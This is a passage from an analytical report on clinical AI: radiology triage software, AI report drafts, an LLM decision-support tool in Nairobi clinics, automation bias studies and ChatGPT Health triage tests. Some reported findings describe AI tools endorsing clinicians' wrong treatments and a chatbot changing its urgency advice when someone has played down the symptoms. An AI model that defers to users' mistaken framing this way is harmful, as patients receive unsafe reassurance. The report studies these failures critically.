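Another explanation is that the radiologists did worse. The study treated the report of the one radiologist on duty as the truth. If that radiologist overlooked a bleed at 4 a.m. and the program found it, the finding would have counted as a false alarm. If the radiologist mistook an artefact for blood and the program did not, that would have counted as a miss.

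The difference could also be chance, because only 96 of the scans came from the night shift. If bleeding was as common then as in the whole study, about 60 of those scans showed a bleed, and the gap between day and night detection rates amounts to two patients. The researchers report a statistically significant difference between shifts but call the result "hypothesis-generating", which seems right.

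The difference in speed was much larger. The program's result was available after 12 minutes on average at any hour, while the radiologist's signed report took 71. Most of that time was probably queueing and paperwork, but the treating doctor still has to wait. It is uncertain whether doctors would use the extra hour. Damar and colleagues cite a study in which an AI system for sorting brain scans, in live use at a hospital, did not significantly speed up reports or make radiologists more accurate.

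### AI drafts that a radiologist signs

Aidoc is also developing a program called First Read that drafts a whole report for a radiologist to correct and sign. In November 2026 the company released results from more than 20,000 CTs and chest X-rays. Independent specialists graded the finished reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), they found discrepancies likely to matter clinically in 2.4% of CT reports written with a draft and 4.4% of those written without one. For chest X-rays the figures were 3.3% and 4.8%.

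These are a company's own preliminary results for a product it hopes to sell, and they are informative only if the scans in the two groups were equally difficult. If the results hold up, the benefit is considerable, since two fewer discrepancies per 100 CTs is twice the difference between day and night reads at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona.

This result measures the radiologist and the program together, though. A radiologist looked at every scan and may have removed many errors from the drafts, so the 2.4% doesn't show what would happen if a clinic acted on the drafts without a radiologist checking them.

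Other AI drafts have needed a lot of correction. In a study described in *AI and Chest X-Rays*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, chest radiologists accepted 64% of more than 1,500 AI reports without changes. Eun Kyoung Hong, a chest radiologist at Stanford, compared four report-writing models and found that the share of acceptable reports ranged from 28% to 67%. She points out that correcting a poor draft can take as long as writing a report from scratch.

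### The argument over letting AI report alone

Radiologists debated autonomous reading of chest X-rays at the society's 2025 meeting. Warren Gefter of the University of Pennsylvania argued that current models are not accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough. His colleague Saurabh Jha argued that doctors no longer use chest X-rays to make diagnoses, so reporting them no longer requires medical training and AI can do it alone. In an informal poll, 68.4% of respondents sided with Gefter.

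Jha's argument depends on whether a patient can get further imaging after the X-ray, so it is strongest in the hospitals that need autonomous reading least. In a rich country's hospital, a patient who still looks ill after a normal X-ray can have a CT. In a clinic with only an X-ray machine, the X-ray may be the only image the patient ever gets, and staff use it for diagnosis because they have no alternative.

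Hong objects that 15% to 20% of AI-written reports, by her estimate, contain invented or unsupported statements. She expects researchers to solve that problem soon, and AIRead's rate of 0.3% in Seoul suggests that one company largely has. She also objects that nobody has settled who is legally responsible when an AI misses something, a problem that better software will not solve.

### Clearing normal X-rays: 0.05% or 0.25%?

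A more modest form of autonomy is to let the AI report only the scans it classifies as normal and pass the rest to a radiologist. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a large British test of how this might work. For a year, a commercial program analysed 63,083 adult chest X-rays at five NHS hospital sites. In this "silent" trial, radiologists reported the X-rays as usual and nobody acted on the program's output.

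The program classified 50,661 of the X-rays as abnormal and 12,422 as normal. The researchers used separate software to sort the radiologists' reports the same way, and experts reviewed the cases where the program and the report disagreed. After excluding 412 cases in which the sorting software had misclassified the report, they identified 31 clinically significant findings that the program had missed. Storey and colleagues give this as a miss rate of 0.05%.

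The published rate is 31 divided by all 63,083 X-rays, but a radiologist would have read 50,661 of those anyway. Only the 12,422 patients whose X-rays the program called normal would lose their human reader. Among them, the rate is 31 ÷ 12,422, or 0.25%, which is one patient in 400 and five times the published rate.

Each choice of denominator answers a different question:

| Denominator | Number | 31 misses as a share | What the rate measures |
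|---|---|---|---|
| All X-rays | 63,083 | 0.05% | The effect on the department as a whole |
| X-rays the program called normal | 12,422 | 0.25% | The risk to a patient whose X-ray no radiologist reads |
| X-rays that were abnormal | About 29,600 | 0.10% | How often an abnormal X-ray leads to a significant miss |
| X-rays with a clinically significant finding | Not published | Unknown | The risk to a patient who has something seriously wrong |

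The first rate is the product of two others, the share of X-rays that the program clears and the miss rate among those it clears:

0.197 × 0.25% ≈ 0.05%

A company could therefore improve the first rate without making anybody safer. Suppose the program cleared only a tenth as many X-rays, 1,242, with three significant misses among them. The rate over all X-rays would drop to 0.005%, but a patient whose X-ray it cleared would face the same risk as before.

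The same problem affects figures for agreement. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that Aidoc's software for finding blood clots in the lungs agreed with radiologists on 97.8% of 32,501 scans, but on 93.75% of positive scans. The published percentages imply that about 9% of the scans were positive, so a program that called every scan clear would have agreed with the radiologists about 91% of the time.

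Even 0.25% is probably too low an estimate of the British program's miss rate, because the experts reviewed only disagreements and so could not find anything that the radiologist and the program had both missed. But radiologists would also have missed some findings among the 12,422, and the extra risk to patients is only the difference between the program's miss rate and theirs. The trial could not measure the radiologists' miss rate because it used their reports as the standard for judging the program.

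In a trial that RSNA cites, radiologists working without AI took about 189 seconds per chest X-ray. At that speed, skipping 12,422 X-rays would save radiologists roughly 650 hours a year across the five sites, or 21 hours for each significant miss. The true saving is probably smaller, since normal X-rays tend to be quick to read. If radiologists spent those hours on CT scans that would otherwise wait overnight, patients could easily be better off overall. Storey and colleagues more cautiously propose moving the apparently normal X-rays to the back of the queue. A radiologist would then still catch most of the 31 missed findings, but later.

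The program would be far less useful in a clinic with no radiologist. It is set to miss very little, so it called about two-thirds of the normal X-rays abnormal. Of every 1,000 patients, it would flag about 800, about 345 of them wrongly. In a British hospital, a radiologist reviews those 800, but a clinic without one would have to refer four in five patients to a distant hospital or start ignoring the program. The clinic could ask the manufacturer for a less sensitive setting, but then the miss rate would be higher than in the trial.

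### When the AI's misses are worse

If some readers miss more dangerous things than others, comparing them requires looking at the severity of their misses as well as the number. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) reports that a Danish team led by Louis Plesner studied this with chest X-rays from 1,961 patients at four hospitals. Specialists judged 1,231 of the X-rays to show something worth reporting. The hospitals' original reports had detected 87.2% of these and missed 158.

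The team then adjusted a commercial program until it also detected 87.2%, so it made the same number of misses. A chest radiologist graded how serious each miss was, without knowing whether it came from the program or the hospital. The program's misses were more serious on average. Plesner thinks this is because radiologists know why the patient came in and interpret the image accordingly. A radiologist who reads that a patient has been coughing up blood will look hard for a tumour, and may pass over a healed rib fracture.

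An AI with the same miss rate as a radiologist can therefore do more harm. In the formula for harm per read, *e* is the same for both, but the average harm from an uncorrected error is larger for the AI. Plesner concludes that an AI reporting alone must be more sensitive than the radiologist it replaces.

When the team set the program to detect at least 98% of the abnormal X-rays, it had a lower rate of critical misses than the hospitals' reports and correctly cleared between a quarter and a half of the normal ones, depending on the exact setting. At the 98% setting, it missed a 67-year-old woman's tumour that looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining, but it caught the tumour at 99%. The original report missed another woman's faint rib fracture, as did the program at every setting.

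At the 98% setting, the program would clear about 410 of the 1,961 X-rays, and roughly 25 of those (6%) would be abnormal. In Britain the figure was also 6%, before the experts removed labelling errors and minor findings. So if a program like this calls a patient's X-ray normal, the patient can be fairly confident that nothing critical is wrong, but less confident that the X-ray is entirely normal. Plesner wanted a trial in live use before hospitals adopted the method widely.

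### What regulators already allow

European hospitals can already buy software that reports normal scans without a radiologist. Oxipit's ChestLink has had European certification for chest X-rays since 2022. It issues a report when it finds no abnormality and sends every other X-ray to a radiologist. The company aims it at primary care, where most chest X-rays are normal. Clearing the same share of normal X-rays saves more work there than in a hospital where fewer X-rays are normal.

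In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced the same kind of certification for mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*, the AI may report an examination without a radiologist reading it if the software classifies it as clearly normal. At least one radiologist still reads each of the others. The certificate covers organised screening programmes, and Vara must monitor how the software performs at each site.

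The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that screening programmes across Europe have two people read every mammogram, and that the company estimates about 97% are normal. The software could therefore remove much of this work, but no one would read the mammograms it clears. If it misses a cancer, the next chance to find it may be the woman's next screening appointment, usually two or three years later, or a lump she notices herself. As with the British chest X-rays, the rate that matters to her is missed cancers as a share of the women whose mammograms the software cleared, which is higher than missed cancers as a share of everyone screened.

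Both products need a radiologist to be available for every scan the software doesn't clear. They reduce the work of an existing department, but neither could substitute for a radiologist in a clinic that doesn't have one.

In 2021 the World Health Organization recommended that programmes may use software in place of human readers when screening people aged 15 or over for tuberculosis with digital chest X-rays. The recommendation was conditional, and the WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low. The software scores each X-ray, and people whose scores are above a threshold have their sputum tested for the tuberculosis bacterium.

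The sputum test catches false alarms without a radiologist. But a person who scores below the threshold usually gets no test, so a case the software misses goes undetected until that person gets sicker or is screened again. Software that looks only for tuberculosis may also give a low score to an X-ray that shows a different disease, such as lung cancer, and without a human reader nobody would notice. Still, in many of these places the realistic alternative is that no trained person reads the X-ray, and a program that misses a fair number of cases can still find many that would otherwise have gone untreated.

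## AI beside a clinician who cannot fully check it

A clinic without a radiologist can still keep a person in charge by showing the AI's finding to whoever is on duty and letting them decide. Suppose the man with the hole in his gut has a chest X-ray at such a clinic, and a program reports free air under his diaphragm. The clinical officer looks and sees a dark patch on the left. It could be escaped air or the normal bubble of gas in the stomach, which sits in much the same place, and a radiologist could usually tell which. An officer who can't tell has no way to distinguish a true warning from a false alarm, so the decision depends on how far the officer trusts the program.

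### When the last word protects the patient

Advice can be right or wrong, and the clinician can accept or reject it, which gives four outcomes.

| | The clinician accepts the advice | The clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | The patient benefits, if the clinician would otherwise have got it wrong | The clinician's own plan stands, and any benefit is lost |
| The advice is wrong | The patient may come to harm | The clinician has caught the error |

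Giving the clinician the final decision protects patients only if the clinician is more likely to reject wrong advice than right advice. If an AI gives 100 pieces of advice and 90 are right, a clinician who cannot tell which are wrong and accepts 80% of everything will follow 72 right pieces and 8 wrong ones. The advice that reaches patients is still 90% right. An expert who accepts 85 of the 90 right pieces and 2 of the 10 wrong ones raises that to 98%.

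Most clinicians can check some of an AI tool's advice but not all of it. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. An AI tool suggested checking his heart because it was beating fast. She listened, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said she would have missed it on any other day. Once prompted, she could test the suggestion with a stethoscope, but she could not have tested an unfamiliar diagnosis or an unusual drug dose so easily. People defer to software more as its output gets harder to verify, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

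### Orthopaedists reading X-rays at night

At an orthopaedic hospital in Milan, no radiologist works at night, so the orthopaedist on duty reads the X-rays. A radiologist reviews them in the morning, and the hospital recalls patients if the two disagree. In February 2025 the hospital gave its orthopaedists BoneView, a program that draws a box around each suspected fracture. *Fracture Detection on Bone Radiographs* (Albano, Vignati and colleagues, 2026) compared the five months before with the five months after, covering 28,655 patients.

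| | Before the program (13,813 patients) | With the program (14,842 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled for any reason | 31 (0.22%) | 27 (0.18%) |
| Recalled for a missed fracture | 16 (0.12%) | 13 (0.09%) |
| Treatment changed | 9 (0.065%) | 7 (0.047%) |

(The paper prints the last two percentages as 0.0006% and 0.0005%, about a hundred times too low. Those are the fractions with a percent sign added.)

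Recalls fell by about a fifth, but if the program made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 42% of the time (p = 0.42). The counts are compatible with anything from a halving of recalls to a rise of a third. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 0.22% to 0.18%, the researchers would have needed about 175,000 patients in each period, which would take this hospital five years before the change and five years after. Detecting even a halving would have required about 21,000 in each period. The study therefore makes a very large benefit unlikely, but a small benefit, no effect and some harm all remain possible. Albano and colleagues acknowledge that their study was too small.

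The recall count is also hard to interpret, because in the second period the radiologist saw the program's boxes too. Three patients came back for extra X-rays after the program had marked something doubtful, and none had in the first period. The boxes may have raised the count by making the morning review more thorough, or lowered it if both doctors took the absence of a box as reassurance.

These orthopaedists had 5 to 30 years of experience, worked in a specialist centre and had examined the patient themselves. They lacked a radiologist but knew fractures well, so they had little to gain from the program and were well placed to dismiss its mistakes. No patient whose treatment changed needed an operation that the orthopaedist hadn't already planned. Albano and colleagues conclude that their results do not support using the program on these night shifts. A general doctor in a small hospital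 might gain more from the program's boxes but would also find it harder to recognise a wrong one.

### An AI adviser in Nairobi's clinics

The fullest evidence on less expert users comes from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi staffed largely by clinical officers. Its AI Consult tool sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, at several points in a visit. The officer, who still makes every decision, sees a green tick if the model finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, or a red pop-up that they must acknowledge before continuing.

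*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits in early 2025, though its two comparison groups add up to 39,579. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of its clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had it, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. After a one-month run-in period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (margin of error about 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (about 7% to 18%).

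The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. That is a large gain for software, but by the panel's standards, about half of the patients still received flawed treatment.

The panel judged notes and never saw patients. The tool prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was 600 characters long with it and 490 without, so some of the improvement may be in record-keeping rather than in care. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance. However, random disagreement is more likely to hide a real difference than to create one. OpenAI funded the study and chose the raters, and several of the researchers work there.

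In the running-in month, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the comparison group, where the software generated alerts but did not display them. Treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be due to chance. Penda then fixed some technical problems, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and told each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the comparison group.

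The larger reductions in error came after this campaign, so they reflect both the software and the management effort. The campaign also risks encouraging clinicians to follow bad alerts as well as good ones, because it ranks them on how often they leave a visit in red. A visit stays red whether the clinician rightly overrules a bad alert or ignores a good one.

Physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended in red and 21% of those that ended in green. Clinicians therefore have good reason to think again after a red alert, but they would still miss errors if they treated a green tick as an all-clear.

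The cases Penda's safety team reviewed included one death in each group. The patient who died in the AI group was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The tool issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but alerts did not display reliably in those early weeks, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. The team found no case in which the tool's advice had created a new danger. However, it relied on 12 reports that staff had chosen to file, and voluntary reporting probably misses many errors, as with vRad's databank.

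### The randomised trial and its two answers

The trial by Agweyu and colleagues, which ran at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025, measured patient outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed more advanced care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death.

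Treatment failed slightly more often with AI (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). After adjustment, however, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a margin of error from 0.55 to 1.08. When an outcome is this rare, an odds ratio is almost the same as a ratio of risks, so 0.77 means the adjusted risk was about 23% lower with AI.

This can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics. In the invented example below, AI cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, yet the AI group has more failures overall because more of its patients attend the clinic where people are sicker.

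| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 18 of 600 (3%) | 12 of 300 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 7 of 700 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 21 of 1,000 (2.1%) | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) |

The real groups were very uneven. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. The statistical model in effect compares officers within the same clinic and allows for some officers having more failures than others whatever tools they use. The uneven split across clinics is the most likely explanation for the reversal, but Agweyu and colleagues do not report failure rates for each clinic, so readers can't check this.

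The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, and the researchers used it for their main analysis. It still doesn't show that AI helped. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the plausible range runs from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. One of them, Bilal Mateen, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

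### What the officers did with the advice

Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with red alerts. They judged 918 to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 (4.2%) unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed 19.5% of the advice fully and 57.3% partly, and rejected 23.2%. The counts in the trial's flow diagram appear to give this breakdown:

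| Panel's view of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate (918) | 180 | 532 | 206 |
| Neutral (40) | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate (42) | 9 | 16 | 17 |

The officers could tell good advice from bad to some extent, since they rejected 40% of the bad advice and 22% of the good. But they followed 25 of the 42 pieces of bad advice at least in part, so they failed to stop most of the tool's errors.

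The panel thought that 71.6% of the officers' decisions on the advice were unjustified, usually because the officers did not fully follow good advice. Of the 716 decisions the panel faulted, officers followed the advice only partly in 487, rejected it in 214, and followed it fully in 15.

That verdict may be too harsh. The panel worked from notes, and an officer may have had reasons that weren't recorded, such as a medicine that was out of stock or a patient who couldn't pay for a test. The panel had also read the AI's advice, which could have influenced its judgment of the right answer.

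An earlier study of the same clinics looks worse for the officers. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when officers had to click a button to get advice. Reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%), and officers adopted 67 of these at least partly, or 58%. Where the officer's own plan posed a risk, the AI's advice reduced it in 118 visits, but in another 362 the officer ignored helpful advice and carried on. By that count officers used about 25% of the advice that could have made a patient safer. (The paper gives 22%, apparently because it includes 58 visits in which the tool offered no useful guidance.)

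Officers' apparent preference for bad advice over good can be explained by how easy the bad advice was to follow. When the researchers re-examined the 37 most serious cases, they found that in most of them the tool had failed to object to something, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already written down. Officers could "follow" such advice by carrying on as planned, whereas following helpful advice usually meant changing the plan. An AI that agrees with a clinician's mistake may therefore add no new error, but it gives the clinician less reason to doubt the decision.

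Some of the tool's mistakes were easy for a local clinician to spot. It flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, though that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres, and it expanded "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the officer had meant "fair general condition". Officers told researchers that poorly fitting answers made them lose confidence in the tool. A plausible wrong diagnosis doesn't have this effect because nobody notices it. Obvious mistakes do little direct harm, but they can lead officers to ignore the next warning, which may be right.

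### Why fewer errors may not show up in patients

Much of what a primary care clinic treats gets better by itself, as Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. A child with a viral cold will usually be well within two weeks, whether given an unnecessary antibiotic or only rest and fluids. The panel would mark the antibiotic visit as an error, but neither outcome would count as a treatment failure.

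Korom and colleagues found about 7 fewer treatment errors per 100 visits, but the effect on failures within 14 days could be much smaller. As a rough calculation, if one such error in 50 leads to a failure (an invented figure), the tool prevents about 0.14 failures per 100 visits, lowering the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.86%. A trial would need roughly 140,000 patients in each group to detect that difference reliably.

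Fourteen days is also too short for the harm from some errors to appear. Untreated high blood pressure may cause damage years later, and the harm from needless antibiotics falls partly on other people, through resistant bacteria. Whether patients seek care elsewhere can also be a misleading sign of poor care. In Korom and colleagues' study, 7.9% of patients who received an inappropriate medicine did so, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones, perhaps because the first group were pleased to leave with the medicine they expected.

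Another explanation is that the tool improved notes more than care. In the trial, the odds that the panel would judge the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI, and the odds for treatment plans were 1.71 times as high. But the researchers found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use, new diagnoses of high blood pressure or the care of malnourished children. The antibiotic and malnutrition comparisons covered only about 300 patients each, but the one for high blood pressure covered more than 5,500. Antibiotic spending was about 15 cents a patient lower with AI. The model cost 4 cents a patient, so even a small health benefit would make it good value.

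The trial provides better evidence about how large any benefit could be than about whether the tool causes rare harm. In the abstract, the researchers call the AI's help "safe", and reviewers did not blame the tool for any of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths during the study. Even if the tool seriously harmed none of the 4,693 patients, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as one in about 1,600. At that rate, the tool would seriously harm about 250 people across the 400,000 visits Penda handles in a year. The researchers warn that finding no difference is not evidence of equal safety.

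Penda's clinics are also far from the least supported. They are urban and have laboratories, regular audits and colleagues who review each other's work. Agweyu and colleagues think a less well-run clinic might benefit more from the tool because its care has more room to improve. Such a clinic would also have fewer people to notice when the tool was wrong.

The tool used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and much more capable models have since replaced it. A newer model should bring the rate of bad advice below 4.2%. But most of the benefit was lost because officers did not act on good advice, and a newer model would not by itself change that. If errors become rare, clinicians may also reasonably stop looking for them and catch a smaller share.

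### Automation bias

In Nairobi, too little reliance on AI was a more common problem than too much. Laboratory-style experiments have mostly studied excessive reliance, known as automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it, acting on wrong advice and overlooking problems that the system fails to flag.

In the best-known radiology experiment, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, breaks down the results by the radiologists' experience.

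| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half the cases right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. According to the review, these figures should not be applied directly to practice because the AI was simulated. A product that was wrong 30% of the time might also lose its users' trust fairly soon.

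Advice attributed to people can have the same effect. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as AI advice. Wrong advice made physicians less accurate whichever label it carried. A junior doctor faces a similar risk when a confident senior colleague is mistaken.

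Doctors trained in AI can evidently benefit a great deal from its good advice, but its errors can still mislead them. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, such doctors received language-model advice either with or without errors. Those who saw the errors scored 14 percentage points lower, according to *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a summary of a talk on the research published by KAUST, a Saudi university. The summary describes the loss as relative to doctors with no AI, but the trial's abstract compares it with error-free advice, so part of the gap may be help that the doctors missed out on. A companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, tested 60 similarly trained doctors, and those with a language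 model scored 27.5 points higher than those without, according to the same summary.

An AI's advice can introduce more errors than it corrects, even when experts seldom change their minds. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of cancerous cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a key threshold 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make the harmful switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

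Some researchers think that experiments exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did realistic versions of their own work, the bias was much weaker or absent. This is more reassuring for a hospital with radiologists than for a clinical officer, who has every reason to take care but may lack the knowledge that protected those experts.

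Experts can be more sceptical of AI than of each other. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) describes a Strasbourg study in which four radiologists read mammograms from 220 women, already marked up by either an AI or another radiologist. The odds that these second readers would overturn a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. They also corrected more errors when they knew whether the first reader was an AI or a radiologist (19.1%) than when they did not (13.6%).

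Although the second readers were sceptical of the AI, final decisions were right less often after an AI reading (80.8%) than after a human one (85.0%), mainly because the AI raised more false alarms than the second readers removed. They also dismissed the AI's mark in 13 readings where it had correctly found a cancer.

Across human and AI first readings, the second readers corrected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but only 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). As with the trainees' omissions in Nottingham, a miss left the next reader with nothing to question. These readers were radiologists who had learned the program's typical failures beforehand and knew how accurate it was. More than a third of the women had cancer, which probably kept the readers alert. A clinical officer with an X-ray that the software has called normal has none of these advantages.

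One remedy is to withhold the AI's advice when it is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found that it reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased the number of conditions they missed. For a patient with a perforated gut, a missed condition is the more dangerous error, so a clinic would want software that flags its uncertainty and recommends a referral.

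People who can't check AI often have the most to gain from it, so keeping it from all of them would also do harm. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions significantly improved less experienced doctors' diagnoses of rare blood diseases but didn't improve specialists' diagnoses. When the model's answers were biased, most of that gain disappeared.

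## AI used by patients and litigants with no professional present

Suppose the man with the hole in his gut is at home at 3 a.m. and asks a chatbot whether the bad stomach ache he has had since midnight can wait. He doesn't mention that the pain came on within seconds or that his belly has gone hard, because he doesn't know that either matters. A doctor would find out by asking questions and pressing on his abdomen. The chatbot can ask questions too, but it has to rely on his answers, and he can judge its advice only by how sensible it sounds. If it tells him to rest and he gets worse, the surgeon who eventually operates may never hear about the conversation.

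A patient who uses AI without a professional supplies the evidence, judges the answer and acts on it, all without medical training. The clinical officers in Nairobi could not check all of the AI's advice either, but they had some training and had examined the patient. People who go to court without a lawyer are in a similar position to the patient, except that an opponent and a judge read what they file.

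### Who asks, and when

More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026). In the United States, seven in ten of these conversations take place outside clinic hours, which the company defines as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. Most people are therefore asking when it would be hard to check the answer with their own doctor. The figure isn't evidence that they turn to ChatGPT because the clinic is closed, since a clinic that keeps those hours on weekdays is closed for 73% of the week, and questions asked at random times would produce about the same share.

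OpenAI also counted more than 580,000 health messages a week from American "hospital deserts", places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. Its state-by-state table for "a sample month" adds up to about 555,000, which is roughly one week's worth at that rate, so one of the two figures may be mislabelled. Many of the messages may not be about symptoms, since health messages also include questions about insurance.

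The company gives only anecdotes about what people do with the answers. In one, a woman in San Francisco asked about her mother in Indonesia, who had suddenly lost vision. The family blamed tiredness, but ChatGPT warned that it could be dangerously high blood pressure and possibly a stroke. The mother measured her blood pressure, found it was high and went to hospital. Unlike the man at 3 a.m., the mother had a simple way to test the advice.

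### Why a good model may not help its user

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford-led randomised study, found that language models did well when tested alone, but people using them did not. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji argues that such tools should be judged on how they perform in real-world triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care), where he thinks human clinicians still do better.

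An invented example shows how an accurate model can still fail to get many patients to hospital. Of 100 people with an emergency, suppose 80 mention the symptom that identifies it. The model recognises the emergency in 95% of those 80 cases, or 76, and three-quarters of those 76 people follow its advice, so only 57 of the 100 go to hospital. A perfect model would raise that to 60. Getting more people to mention the right symptom or act on the advice would help much more, and a chatbot could do some of that by asking good questions. A test in which researchers type in a complete description of the case measures only how often the model recognises an emergency when it has the right information.

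### Emergencies that ChatGPT Health rated too low

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it between January 9 and 11, when it ran on GPT-5-mini in its "thinking" mode. They wrote 30 patient stories, each in one version with test results and one with only symptoms and history. They then varied details such as the patient's race and sex, whether somebody had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced obstacles to getting care. That gave 960 conversations. Three physicians had decided beforehand how urgent each case was, and in half of the stories they accepted only one answer:

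| Correct advice | Responses | Rated too low | Rated too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | Not possible | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 51.6% | Not possible |

The widely reported 51.6% comes from only two illnesses. Of the 33 emergencies that the chatbot rated too low, 28 involved an asthma attack and five involved diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and in the version with test results, these suggested that the patient's breathing was starting to fail. ChatGPT Health usually advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, often noting that the patient could still speak in full sentences.

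The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. The chatbot got all 128 of these cases right. It missed 33 of 192 cases (17%) across all six illnesses. Neither 52% nor 17% is an estimate of how many real emergencies it would miss, because the researchers chose the illnesses instead of sampling them from real users. A perforated ulcer might look like a textbook emergency or a vague stomach ache, depending on what the man typed.

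Extra information didn't always help. The chatbot sent the diabetic patient to the emergency department every time when it had only the symptoms, but gave the wrong advice 5 out of 16 times when it also had test results, some of which it interpreted as reassuring. In borderline cases, its advice shifted in 13.3% of conversations where somebody had played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% of the others. A real user may well pass on such an opinion, as the family in Indonesia could have done with its theory about tiredness.

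ChatGPT Health was also supposed to show a crisis-line alert to users at high risk of suicide. For one patient who had identified a method, the alert appeared in all 16 conversations without test results and in none of the 16 with them. By category, the alert appeared in 16 of 96 conversations about active suicidal thoughts with a method, 23 of 96 about active thoughts without a method, and 2 of 32 about passive thoughts. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the senior researcher, Girish Nadkarni, calls the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk", but the counts look more erratic than inverted.

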